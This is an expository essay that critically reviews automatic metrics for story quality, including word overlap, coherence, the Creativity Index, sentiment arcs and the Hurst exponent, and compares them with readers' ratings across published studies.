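The opening about Marta could begin a good lighthouse story, but the only word it shares with the reference is "the". The other opening is nonsense but scores much higher because it reuses most of the reference's words. Word overlap makes more sense for translation, since two good translators would both have to mention the lamp.

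Real stories show the same problem. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, collected stories by people and by ten systems, none newer than 2021, and had three raters score each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria. One prompt was about an exterminator who dies and has to fight every creature he killed. The raters gave one of the machine stories the same average as the human story for relevance, coherence and complexity, a slightly lower one for engagement, and slightly higher ones for empathy and surprise. Its BLEU score was 0.01, while the human story scored 1.00 because it was its own reference. Another machine story also scored 0.01, although the raters found it much less relevant to the prompt. Three raters are very few, but adding more would not change the BLEU scores, which depend only on overlap with the human story.

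Newer overlap scores such as BERTScore compare embeddings instead of exact words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word or sentence, so that similar meanings get similar lists. This helps when one text has "lantern" and the other has "lamp", but it doesn't help much with stories, because a good story with a different plot isn't a paraphrase of the reference. The two machine stories had BERTScores of 0.50 and 0.52.

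### Coherence from one sentence to the next

A coherence score needs no reference. One common version turns each sentence into an embedding and measures how similar each sentence is to the next. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical sentences and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For a story of S sentences with embeddings e₁ to e_S, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, define

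local coherence = (cos(e₁, e₂) + cos(e₂, e₃) + … + cos(e_S₋₁, e_S)) / (S − 1)

Their other sentence-level score, adapted from a 2008 method by Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata, tracks characters and objects from one sentence to the next. For each pair of neighbouring sentences, the program lists every character or object in either sentence. It gives each one 1 point if it appears in both sentences, plus half a point if it also has the same grammatical role (subject, object or other) in both. The program divides the total by the number of items listed, then averages the results over all pairs. The highest possible score is 1.5.

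| Two neighbouring sentences | In both | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna opened the letter. Anna opened the letter. | Anna, letter | 1.5 |
| Anna opened the letter. The letter was blank. | letter | 0.5 |
| I never met Clara. Clara's kitchen always smelled of burnt toast. | Clara | 0.25 |
| Anna opened the letter. In Lisbon, a train was late. | nothing | 0 |

Exact repetition gets the maximum score here and a cosine similarity of 1. The change of scene scores zero, even if the late train is carrying the person who wrote the letter. In the example about Clara, the narrator is apparently lying, and the contradiction might be the most important clue in the story. But the contradiction doesn't affect the score, which is low only because the kitchen and the toast are new.

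Delayed revelations are a problem for a similar reason. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, use Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926) as their main example. Its narrator, a doctor who helps the detective, turns out to be the murderer. One clue is a moved chair, which points to where the doctor hid a recording device for his false alibi. The chair's first mention tends to lower the score because it introduces a new object. The explanation comes much later, so comparing neighbouring sentences can't capture the connection.

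Marco and colleagues calculated both scores for the stories that Chhun and colleagues had collected. Readers had given the human stories an average of 4.43 out of 5 for coherence, and the GPT-2 (2019) stories 3.29. But the GPT-2 stories scored higher for characters and objects, at 0.17 against 0.12, and the similarity of neighbouring sentences was almost the same in both groups.

The two scores can also contradict each other. Marco and colleagues applied them to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 (both 2023). Neighbouring sentences were less similar in the magazine's stories, with an average of 0.31 against 0.35 to 0.41 for the models. Yet the magazine's stories scored about twice as high for continuity of characters and objects, at 0.12 against 0.05 to 0.06. A developer could therefore report that the models were more coherent than the professionals,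 or less, depending on the choice of formula. (Expert readers clearly preferred the magazine's stories.)

### Clues and endings

For a mystery, a better test of coherence would be whether the clues support the solution. Wagner and colleagues designed one for detective stories, along with a matching measure of surprise. Both depend on whom a reader would suspect after each paragraph. Let A be the share of paragraphs at which a reader's main suspect is the real culprit. Then

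surprise = 1 − A(gullible reader)

coherence = A(well-informed reader)

fair play = A(well-informed reader) − A(gullible reader)

Fair play is the detective writers' rule that the reader should have a real chance of solving the mystery, but not an easy one. If a story has 25 paragraphs, and the gullible reader is correct after 5 of them and the well-informed reader after 16, the story scores 0.80 for surprise, 0.64 for coherence and 0.44 for fair play.

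Wagner and colleagues used language models to simulate both readers. For the gullible reader, they told OpenAI's o3-mini (2025) to treat the events as real and ignore the possibility of misdirection. For the well-informed reader, they stopped the story at several points, had the model that wrote it continue it 5 to 20 times, and counted how often each suspect turned out to be guilty.

They also prove that surprise and coherence limit each other for any single reader. Let m be how far the reader is misled, compared with having no idea who did it. Let c be how much the clues would tell an ideal detective, and g how far the reader falls short of that detective. Then m + c can't exceed g. A reader who interprets every clue perfectly has a g of 0, so if the clues are any use, that reader can't be misled. Real readers can still experience both surprise and coherence, because the solution changes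 how they understand the earlier clues. This is a good reason not to score a mystery with one number from a single pass through the text.

The evidence that the scores match readers' impressions is much weaker. Twenty people read 54 machine-written stories and 11 by Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle, guessing the culprit after each paragraph and rating each story at the end. The models that wrote the stories ranged from small 2024 models to Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026). The surprise score had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with how surprising readers found the stories. The coherence score's correlation with readers' ratings was 0.11 when it used the simulated reader's guesses and 0.16 when it used people's own guesses.

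Wagner and colleagues regard these results as support for their scores because all three correlations are statistically significant. But significance only means that the true correlation is probably not zero, and a correlation of 0.15 would help very little in choosing between two mysteries. Wagner and colleagues reasonably point out that ratings also reflect the prose and the characters. Readers found the machine-written stories about as surprising as the real ones, perhaps because a badly constructed ending is surprising too.

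The surprise score looks more useful for comparing groups of stories. It averaged 0.64 for ten of Christie's Poirot stories and 0.34 for nine Sherlock Holmes stories, which fits Christie's reputation for misdirection.

### Variety within a story

Variety scores are meant to catch the repetition that coherence scores reward. The simplest is the number of different words, N, divided by the total number of words, C. It falls as a text gets longer, because any writer has to reuse words like "the". Tutone and colleagues use a version that corrects for this by dividing N by the number of different words one would expect from C random draws out of a vocabulary of V words:

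corrected variety = N / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C))

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 100 random draws should give about 95 different words, and 1,000 draws about 632. The corrected score divides the number of different words in a text by this expected number. A 100-word text with 60 different words and a 1,000-word text with 398 both score 0.63, although their uncorrected scores, which divide by the text's length, are 0.60 and 0.40. The same calculation works for longer sequences of words.

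The correction assumes that every word is equally likely, which is far from true of English. It also barely changes the scores of short stories. With a more realistic vocabulary of 30,000 words, the expected number of different words in a 400-word story is 397.

Another score measures variety of meaning as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of sentences in the story. Tutone and colleagues interpret a score near 0 as a story that keeps repeating itself and a score near 1 as a series of unconnected sentences, so a good story should fall somewhere in between. This score is nearly the reverse of the local coherence score, which compares only neighbouring sentences, so raising one tends to lower the other.

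Neither variety score depends on order. Shuffling a story's words doesn't change the number of different words, and shuffling its sentences doesn't change the average difference between them. Moving the confession in a murder mystery to the second paragraph would therefore leave both scores the same. Tutone and colleagues tested the scores on 200 stories, including some by GPT-5.2 (2025), and found that both had weak, mostly negative correlations with readers' ratings.

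Scores can detect repetition across stories quite well. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, looked for common sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models, mostly from a 2024 dataset. About 97 per cent of the models' plots contained at least one of these patterns, compared with 77 per cent of the human ones. In one pattern that recurred in the models' plots, a character's life or journey "takes a turn when" he or she meets someone. A reader would surely notice this repetition by the tenth plot, though the pattern might not bother them in a single one.

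### The Creativity Index

A story can have a varied vocabulary and still consist largely of stock phrases. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text one could assemble from phrases that are already on the web. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, compared texts with a collection of 900 million web documents. For a minimum length L, a program finds every sequence of L or more words in the text that also occurs in the collection. U(L) is the share of the text's words that lie outside all of those sequences. In the usual setup,

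Creativity Index = U(5) + U(6) + … + U(12)

Suppose that, in the 12-word sentence "It was a dark and stormy night, and then the accordion confessed," the only sequences of five or more words found on the web are the first seven words and parts of them. For lengths 5, 6 and 7, five of the 12 words lie outside the match, so U is 0.42. For lengths 8 to 12 there is no match, so U is 1. The index is 6.25 out of a possible 8. A published novel would score 0 if the collection contained a copy of it, so Lu and colleagues excluded copies and quotations of the human texts.

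They found that the index was 66.2 per cent higher for professional authors and well-known speakers than for models. The models were GPT-3 (2020), ChatGPT (2022), Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2 (both 2023), and OLMo Instruct (2024). The 66.2 per cent is an average of the gaps for novels (52.2 per cent), poems (31.1 per cent) and speeches (115.3 per cent), so the relevant figure for fiction is 52.2 per cent. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

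Training on people's preferences lowered the models' index by 30.1 per cent on average. When the program also counted close paraphrases as matches, the fall was 8.9 per cent. This suggests that the training narrowed the models' wording more than their content, which would fit the fall in surprisal that Nik Khah and Bahreini measured.

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones are harder to test because nobody outside the companies knows what text they were trained on. For GPT-4 (2023), Lu and colleagues replaced the web documents with text written by three smaller models, and human novelists scored 30.3 per cent higher. I give this result less weight because machine-written text is bound to contain more of the phrases that models tend to use.

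The size of the gap also depends heavily on the settings. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* reports the index for its film plots with two text collections and several length ranges, and averages the U values instead of summing them.

| Collection | Lengths | Human plots | Model plots | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 5 only | 0.48 | 0.26 | 85% |
| Dolma sample | 5 to 11 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 12% |
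| Pile sample | 5 only | 0.65 | 0.47 | 38% |
| Pile sample | 5 to 11 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 6% |

The human plots do better in every row, so the direction of the difference seems fairly solid, but the gap can be large or small depending on the settings. The choice of plots may also have favoured the human side, since Lu, Liu and colleagues left out the synopses of well-known films.

As with perplexity, a high score doesn't guarantee good prose. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction. In the main study, half of the passages came from *The New Yorker* and half from two open models, OLMo (2024) and OLMo-2 (2025). An expression counted as creative if a writer found that it was original and that it made sense both on its own and in context. For the quarter of expressions whose wording was rarest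 in the models' training text, about 91 per cent of judgements were "not creative".

That sounds worse than it is, because the writers found only about 7 per cent of all expressions original. Each standard deviation of rarity roughly doubled the odds that an expression was judged creative. But a quarter of the creative expressions had wording less rare than average. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised as vivid and foreboding. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 (2025) had a character pray "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase was among the rarest in the study, but a writer judged that it didn't work in context. In passages by the two OLMo models, rarer phrases were less likely to fit their context, while in the human passages rarity made no difference. Pushing a model towards a higher index could therefore easily make its prose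 worse.

Saakyan and colleagues tested the index on pairs of passages imitating famous authors, and it helped predict which passage expert writers preferred. But in each pair, a trained writer wrote one passage and a model wrote the other. Lu and colleagues had already shown that the index is good at telling human from machine text, so its predictions may have reflected who wrote each passage more than how good it was.

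### Finding broken text

These scores are most useful for finding badly flawed stories. If a model repeats one ten-word sentence forty times, the story has 400 words but at most ten different ones, so the ratio of different words to total words is at most 0.025. An ordinary story of that length might have a ratio of about 0.5. A program can detect this failure without a human reader, and can check a million stories overnight. The Creativity Index can also find a long passage that a model has copied from the web.

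Such scores are safer for flagging extreme cases than for ranking everything in between. Very high similarity between neighbouring sentences may indicate a loop, and very low similarity may mean that the text has become incoherent. Someone should read each flagged text before discarding it, because a ballad with a refrain also repeats itself, and a story may be fragmented on purpose. The flags are likely to be most useful for small models and versions still in training, since the strongest models now rarely produce loops or gibberish.

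## Sentiment scores and the shape of stories

The scores for coherence and variety would hardly change if a happy ending became a sad one. Sentiment scores are meant to reflect that difference. A program scores how positive or negative the wording is at each point in a story and draws a line through the results. This line, called the sentiment arc, is supposed to show how the feeling rises and falls.

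### From words to an arc

The simplest programs use a sentiment dictionary, a list of words that people have rated from negative to positive. One widely used list covers about 20,000 English words. The programs look up each word, average the scores over a sentence or a longer stretch of text, and then smooth the series so that the general trend stands out from the jumps between neighbouring sentences. A simple smoothing method is a moving average, which replaces each score with the average of that score and those on either side.

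Here is an invented passage:

> It had been a wonderful year. The bank had been kind enough to take the house. By autumn the doctor was no longer hopeful about Martin. That evening she laid two plates, then put one back. The soup was not bad.

Suppose the dictionary contains only four of these words: "wonderful" (0.9), "kind" (0.7), "hopeful" (0.6) and "bad" (−0.6).

| Sentence | Score | Average of three | What the program misses |
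|---|---|---|---|
| The wonderful year | 0.9 | | Irony |
| The kind bank | 0.7 | 0.73 | Irony |
| The doctor | 0.6 | 0.43 | "No longer" |
| The two plates | 0 | 0 | Understatement |
| The soup | −0.6 | | "Not" |

The arc starts happy and falls to neutral. A reader would probably find the passage sad almost throughout, with a little comfort from the soup at the end. Smoothing doesn't help, because the first three errors are all in the same direction.

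Some programs have rules for negation and would score the sentence about the soup correctly. Others don't, and *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024) mentions one that scored "he is not too bad" as negative. Irony is harder to detect, since nothing in the sentence about the bank marks "kind" as insincere. *Can Sentiment Analysis Reveal Structure in a Plotless Novel?* (2019) therefore says that a text that depends heavily on irony is a poor test case for these programs.

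### How well the programs match readers

Bizzoni and Feldkamp, in *Sentiment Analysis for Literary Texts*, compared six programs with two people who had studied literature. The two people scored the feeling expressed in each of the 1,923 sentences of Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Their scores had a correlation of 0.65 for single sentences and 0.92 after smoothing. Syuzhet, a dictionary program, had a correlation of only 0.48 with their average score for single sentences. It rated "I am not lucky" as positive, for example. After smoothing, its correlation rose to 0.96, the highest of the six.

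Many of Syuzhet's errors apparently cancelled out, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to trace the arc of a whole novel. But this was one book, and smooth curves correlate easily because they have only a few bends. Smoothing also doesn't guarantee a good match, since VADER, another popular dictionary program, reached a correlation of only 0.68.

Errors from understatement are less likely to cancel out. In 81 of Hemingway's sentences, the two people found feeling where three of the best programs found almost none. They rated one sentence, in which a boy spreads an old army blanket over the old man's shoulders, as very positive, although it contains no emotional words. Feldkamp, Overgaard and colleagues, in *Sentiment Below the Surface*, found the same problem in 6,300 lines from hymns, fairy tales, poems and Hemingway's novel. People found clear feeling in 3,825 of the lines, but a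 language model trained to score tweets rated 1,194 of these, or 31 per cent, as neutral or nearly so. The missed lines tended to have more concrete words and fewer words for inner sensations. Even a moving story would get a flat arc if it were written this way throughout.

The people in these two studies rated the feeling in the text, which may differ from what a reader feels. *Computational Storytelling and Emotions* (Mori, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) cites a screenwriting manual that makes this distinction. In a comedy, the characters may be under stress while the audience laughs at them, and in a thriller, the audience may be terrified for a character who suspects nothing.

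Su, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LitArc-Bench*, therefore asked readers about their own feelings. At a Beijing university, 81 adults read short literary excerpts in Chinese, most of them translations, and rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt after each of seven segments. Each of the 39 excerpts had about 11 readers. Three language models from 2026 did the same task and, like the readers, could not see later segments. For a typical excerpt, the correlation with the readers' average arc was 0.73 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.26 for a sentiment dictionary. An individual reader's arc typically had a correlation of 0.52 with the average of the other readers, so readers did not all experience the same arc.

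Recent language models thus seem to follow readers' feelings much better than word lists do. The test put the dictionary at a disadvantage, because a typical segment had only about 100 Chinese characters, which gave the dictionary's errors little chance to cancel out. The models may also have recognised some of the works. GPT-5.6-sol's pleasantness ratings were about 0.7 points too low on the nine-point scale, so it matched the shape of the arc better than its level. Most research on whether arcs relate to literary success is older and uses dictionaries.

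### Six basic arcs

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut argued that stories have simple shapes that could be fed into a computer. In the shape he called "man in a hole", somebody gets into trouble and gets out again. Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, looked for such shapes in 1,327 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They scored each book with a sentiment dictionary, averaging the scores within a 10,000-word window that they moved through the text.

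They then used singular value decomposition, a method that finds a few basic curves that add up, in different amounts, to each book's arc. A curve can also be added upside down. The three most important curves and their upside-down versions make up the six arcs.

| Curve | Name | Upside down | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rags to riches | Fall | Tragedy |
| Fall, rise | Man in a hole | Rise, fall | Icarus |
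| Rise, fall, rise | Cinderella | Fall, rise, fall | Oedipus |

Each book's arc is a mixture of the curves, so a "Cinderella" novel is one in which that curve makes up a large part of the arc. The result therefore doesn't show that there are only six kinds of story, though people often take it to mean that. The number six also depends partly on the method, which produces the mirror images automatically. When the method is applied to almost any collection of smooth curves, the first components tend to be a slope, a single bend and a double bend. Two other methods of grouping the books gave broadly similar shapes, though the main divisions in one showed four of the six arcs and the other showed five.

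Reagan and colleagues tested whether the shapes were due only to chance by shuffling the words of each book, and the arcs became much less distinct. The result isn't very surprising, but it shows that real books have long stretches of happier and sadder wording.

An arc is not a plot, as Reagan and colleagues stress, since very different events can produce the same fall in sentiment. It doesn't require a story either. Their filters let some non-fiction through, and one of the two books closest to "rags to riches" was a defence of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. An arc also doesn't measure how well a story is told. *Romeo and Juliet* ranked high among the tragedies, but a clumsy retelling could have the same rises and falls.

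The study looked for a link between a book's arc and its success, measured by downloads. Books closest to Icarus, Oedipus and a pattern of two holes in a row were downloaded most. Reagan and colleagues call downloads only a rough proxy, and a few very popular books influenced the result, so it would be unwise to tell a model to write Icarus stories on this evidence. Many machine-written stories are much shorter than the method's 10,000-word window, so it couldn't produce an arc for them. A shorter window would leave more of the errors in the invented passage uncorrected.

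### The Hurst exponent

Later research focused less on the arc's direction and more on its rhythm. The usual measure is the Hurst exponent, H, which describes how far a story's ups and downs persist over short and long stretches. If H is above 0.5, happy passages tend to follow happy ones and sad passages sad ones. If H is below 0.5, the feeling tends to reverse, so a happy passage is soon followed by a sad one. If H is 0.5, the feeling at one point doesn't help predict what comes next.

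To calculate H, a program subtracts the story's average score from each score and keeps a running total. The total climbs during a long happy spell and stays near zero when the feeling alternates quickly. The program then fits a smooth trend to stretches of w words and measures the typical distance, F(w), between the running total and the trend. Longer stretches give larger distances, and H describes how fast they grow:

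F(w) is proportional to w^H

If the distance doubles when the stretches become four times as long, H is 0.5, because 4^0.5 = 2. If the distance becomes 2.3 times as large, H is 0.6, and if it becomes 1.7 times as large, H is 0.4.

Reversing the sign of every sentiment score leaves H unchanged, so H can't distinguish a happy ending from a sad one. It can detect a certain kind of monotony. For example, Hans Christian Andersen's "The Butterfly", in which a butterfly finds fault with one nice flower after another, has a relatively low H.

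### Andersen's fairy tales

*Sentiment Dynamics of Success* (Bizzoni, Peura and colleagues, 2021) compared H for 126 of Andersen's tales in English translation with each tale's average GoodReads rating. The correlation was 0.19, so H accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Many tales had very few ratings, some fewer than ten. Among the 63 tales with more than 30 ratings, the correlation was 0.40, so H accounted for 16 per cent of the variation.

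The higher figure may be closer to the truth, since an average of five ratings is mostly noise. But with only 63 tales, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.59. Fame is another problem, because the tales with the most ratings also tended to be rated higher, and most of the very popular tales had a high H. Readers who have known "The Ugly Duckling" since childhood might rate it highly for reasons unrelated to its rhythm. H is also hard to estimate for a very short text, and "The Princess and the Pea" has only about 350 words.

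Bizzoni and colleagues suggest that values of H between 0.55 and 0.65 might be a "sweet spot" for readers, a balance between monotony and chaos. Their correlations show that ratings tended to rise with H, but a sweet spot would also require ratings to fall again above 0.65. Testing this would take enough tales above that value, and the study reports no such test. Even a clear peak would apply to one author's fairy tales, and the range might differ for a thriller or a novel.

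### Bestsellers, prize winners and the canon

*Good Books are Complex Matters* applies the same measure to the novels that Wu and colleagues scored for perplexity. It compares overlapping groups: 618 canonical novels, 85 by Nobel laureates, 144 from the longlists of two major American prizes, and 228 bestsellers.

Bestsellers had the highest H. Canonical novels, prize-listed novels and those by Nobel laureates were all below the collection's average. A higher H thus went with better ratings among Andersen's tales and with commercial success among novels, but a lower H went with prestige. Variation in sentiment from sentence to sentence, however, was high in both canonical novels and bestsellers, which are often treated as opposites.

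It isn't obvious what these differences mean for a reader. *Good Books are Complex Matters* describes a high H as a sign of greater complexity when it introduces the measure, but as a sign of less complexity when it discusses the bestsellers. Long spells of one mood may make a bestseller easy to follow, while canonical novels may mix their moods more. Or the dictionaries may work less well on canonical prose, and their errors may make the arc look more random.

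The study also tested how much sentiment helps predict which group a novel belongs to. It trained a classifier to distinguish each group from an equal number of other novels, first with all the features and then with one set removed. The F1 scores in the table fall when the classifier misses novels in the group or wrongly includes others. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. The style features are variety of vocabulary, readability and how much a computer can compress the text.

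| Group | All features | Without sentiment | Without style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Nobel laureates | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Prize-listed | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Bestsellers | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| High GoodReads rating | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Removing sentiment made almost no difference for prize-listed novels and none for novels with high GoodReads ratings. For bestsellers, the classifier did better without it. The score fell most for Nobel laureates, but each test there used only about 34 novels, and the score typically varied by 0.07 from one run to the next. None of the changes from removing sentiment was larger than the run-to-run variation. Removing the style features lowered the score for every group.

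Sentiment might carry some information that the other features duplicate, and arcs from newer language models might carry more. On present evidence, though, it is a weak signal, and its direction depends on the kind of success measured. A developer who selected stories for a high H would favour a trait of bestsellers over one of prize-listed novels, with little assurance of either kind of success.

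## Automatic scores tested against readers' ratings

To test perplexity, word overlap or variety, researchers rank many stories by the score and compare that ranking with one based on readers' ratings. The result depends on which stories they choose, what they ask readers, and whether they compare single stories or whole systems. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviews such tests for many kinds of machine-written text. The tests differed in their tasks, correlation measures and quality of human ratings, and they often found no correlation or inconsistent correlations.

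### Single stories and whole systems

A score must rank single stories correctly to help someone pick the best of several, but it only has to be right on average to show which of two models writes better. In this invented example, systems A, B and C each write one story for each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Readers' ratings of A, B, C | Scores of A, B, C | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 2 | 50, 60, 40 | 0.33 |
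| 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 70, 40, 50 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 3 | 60, 70, 30 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 70, 50, 60 | 0.33 |
| System averages | 3.75, 3, 2.25 | 62.5, 55, 45 | 1 |

The tau values for the four prompts average 0, so the score is no help in choosing between stories written for the same prompt. Yet it puts the three systems in exactly the readers' order. It ranked B too high for prompts 1 and 3 and too low for prompts 2 and 4, and these errors cancelled out in the averages. (With only three systems, one random order in six would also match perfectly.)

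Chhun and colleagues call these two measures story-level and system-level correlation. Story-level correlation also matters to a developer who trains a model to raise the score, because the training rewards individual stories. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, found that results for the same scores were inconsistent between the two levels. Machine translation studies commonly find that scores match human ratings well for systems but much less well for single sentences.

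### HANNA

HANNA, the collection that Chhun and colleagues published in 2022, is a useful historical baseline. For each of 96 prompts, it has one story by a person and one by each of ten systems, 1,056 in all. The best of these systems were two versions of GPT-2 (2019). Three paid online workers rated each story for relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy (how well they understood the character's emotions), surprise, engagement and complexity. The researchers rejected judgements made in under 30 seconds and asked each worker to name the first character in the story.

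Chhun and colleagues then tested 72 automatic scores against the readers' ratings. They left the human stories out of the correlations as outliers, because those stories had averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 2.73 for the best system and 1.86 for the worst. With the human stories included, a score that only separated human from machine writing could have appeared to measure quality.

The table gives the best of the 72 scores for each criterion. Reliability is the estimated share of the variation in stories' average ratings that comes from real differences between the stories rather than from who happened to rate them. The correlations are Pearson correlations, shown without their plus or minus signs. They measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

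| Criterion | Reliability of ratings | Best score for single stories | Best score for systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

For single stories, even the best score for surprise accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. Simple counts of repeated three-word sequences and of new words matched the ratings for coherence and surprise better than any more elaborate score. The strongest result, 0.59 for complexity, came from a score that compares sequences of letters with those in the human story. Length may explain part of this result, since a longer story has more room for detail and more chances to match the human story. The workers saw the human story next to the one they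 were rating, which may also have helped scores that use it for comparison.

The high correlations for systems rest on only ten systems. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.98, and picking the best of 72 scores favours those that did well by chance. Kendall's tau was also lower, between 0.4 and 0.7 for most scores. A tau of 0.56 means that a score puts 35 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as readers did and 10 in the opposite order.

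The correlations also depended on which systems were compared, and for most criteria they fell considerably when Chhun and colleagues removed a few. In a separate test, the researchers checked whether each score could be used to identify which of two systems readers had rated higher. DepthScore and BaryScore did very badly, although their system-level correlations were among the highest. A correlation of 0.9 across ten systems is therefore not a reliable guide for a developer choosing between two models.

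Chhun and colleagues concluded that researchers should rely on human ratings, and that those who need an automatic score in the meantime should use a better one than BLEU or ROUGE.

A newer score, from *Towards a Linguistic Evaluation of Narratives* (Maisto, 2026), does somewhat better on the same stories. It measures features of style, such as the depth of subordinate clauses, and compares each story with 23 books. A story scores well if its style is closer to that of prize-winning novels than to that of self-published romances and bestsellers that critics disliked. The score's correlation (tau) with readers' average ratings was 0.345, compared with 0.12 for BLEU and 0.25 for Beluga-13B (2023), the best model judge in the comparison.

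However, Maisto chose the feature weights and the final formula by trying several versions and keeping those that best matched these same ratings, so the scores would probably match readers' ratings less closely on new stories.

### Stories by newer models

HANNA's machine stories were often incoherent, an obvious fault for the scores to detect. Tutone and colleagues published a harder test in August 2026, using 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and 100 by models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words.

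The readers were 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people outside universities. They read the stories blind and rated each one they read from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities: authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility, novelty, originality, surprise, usefulness, value and overall creativity. They could stop whenever they liked. Together they completed 441 evaluations, about 2.2 per story.

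Tutone and colleagues compared these ratings with seven scores: perplexity, the Creativity Index, the corrected variety score, variety of meaning between sentences, and three measures of repeated grammatical patterns. Most of the 77 rank correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index correlated at only 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity, and at no more than 0.11 with any other quality. This agrees with what Saakyan and colleagues found when they asked professional writers about rare phrases.

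Perplexity had weak negative correlations with almost every quality, the strongest with effectiveness (−0.23) and elaboration (−0.21), so readers slightly preferred more predictable stories. The strongest positive correlation (0.29) was between elaboration and how far a computer could compress the story's sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Taken literally, this means readers found stories with more repetitive grammar more elaborate. Length could explain this result too, because longer texts usually compress better.

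The automatic scores matched readers' ratings least well on the machine stories alone. Only variety of meaning had a correlation stronger than 0.2, and it was negative, so readers tended to give lower ratings to stories whose sentences had less to do with each other.

Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in both English and Italian. Many readers probably chose the Italian version, while the Creativity Index and perplexity depend on the exact wording of one version, presumably the English one. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read those in Italian was partly judging a model's prose. Reading in Italian could therefore have weakened the correlations and narrowed the difference between human and machine stories.

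### The model judge in the same study

Tutone and colleagues also had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B (2024), rate the same stories for the same qualities. They asked for each rating separately so that a high mark for fluency could not influence the mark for originality. The table shows average ratings for five of the eleven qualities.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, machine stories |
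|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

Readers rated the machine stories significantly higher for authenticity and elaboration, with no clear difference for the other nine qualities. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher for all eleven. It gave every machine story a perfect 5 for six qualities, including creativity, originality and value, so those scores can't be used to compare the five models.

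The judge's marks for human stories varied more but still matched readers' ratings poorly. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity marks also seem to measure something different from readers' creativity ratings. They correlated most strongly with its elaboration marks and not at all with its surprise marks, whereas readers' creativity ratings correlated with their ratings for all ten other qualities.

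Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so the result is better evidence of a general preference for machine-written prose. The judge's instructions may also have raised its marks. They defined a 5 as clear and strong evidence of the quality, which is easier to achieve than "excellent", the meaning of a 5 for readers. The study used only one judge, which was older than the models it judged, and a newer one might do better.

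### Scores that change direction

Perplexity has no consistent relationship with readers' ratings. *StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) compared it with four sets of ratings, each covering about 200 stories. The table gives rank correlations for perplexity and for MANPLTS, a coherence score from a model trained to distinguish human-written stories from versions with damaged plots.

| Stories | What readers judged | Perplexity | MANPLTS |
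|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from WritingPrompts | How good the story was | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Human, scary stories from Reddit | How good the story was | 0.41 | −0.07 |
| Machine, without serious faults | How much they enjoyed it | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| Machine, some with serious faults | Coherence | −0.70 | 0.73 |

Readers gave higher ratings to human stories with higher perplexity, especially the scary ones. Machine stories with higher perplexity tended to be much less coherent. Selecting for low perplexity would have excluded many incoherent machine stories, but also some of the better scary stories.

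The stories and the question changed together, so it's hard to know which of them reversed the correlation. A plausible explanation is that high perplexity was mostly a sign of confusion in the faulty machine stories and of fresher wording in the human ones. MANPLTS was good at finding incoherent stories but had little relation to which stories people liked. (The coherence ratings came from the same earlier study as MANPLTS, which may have given it an advantage.)

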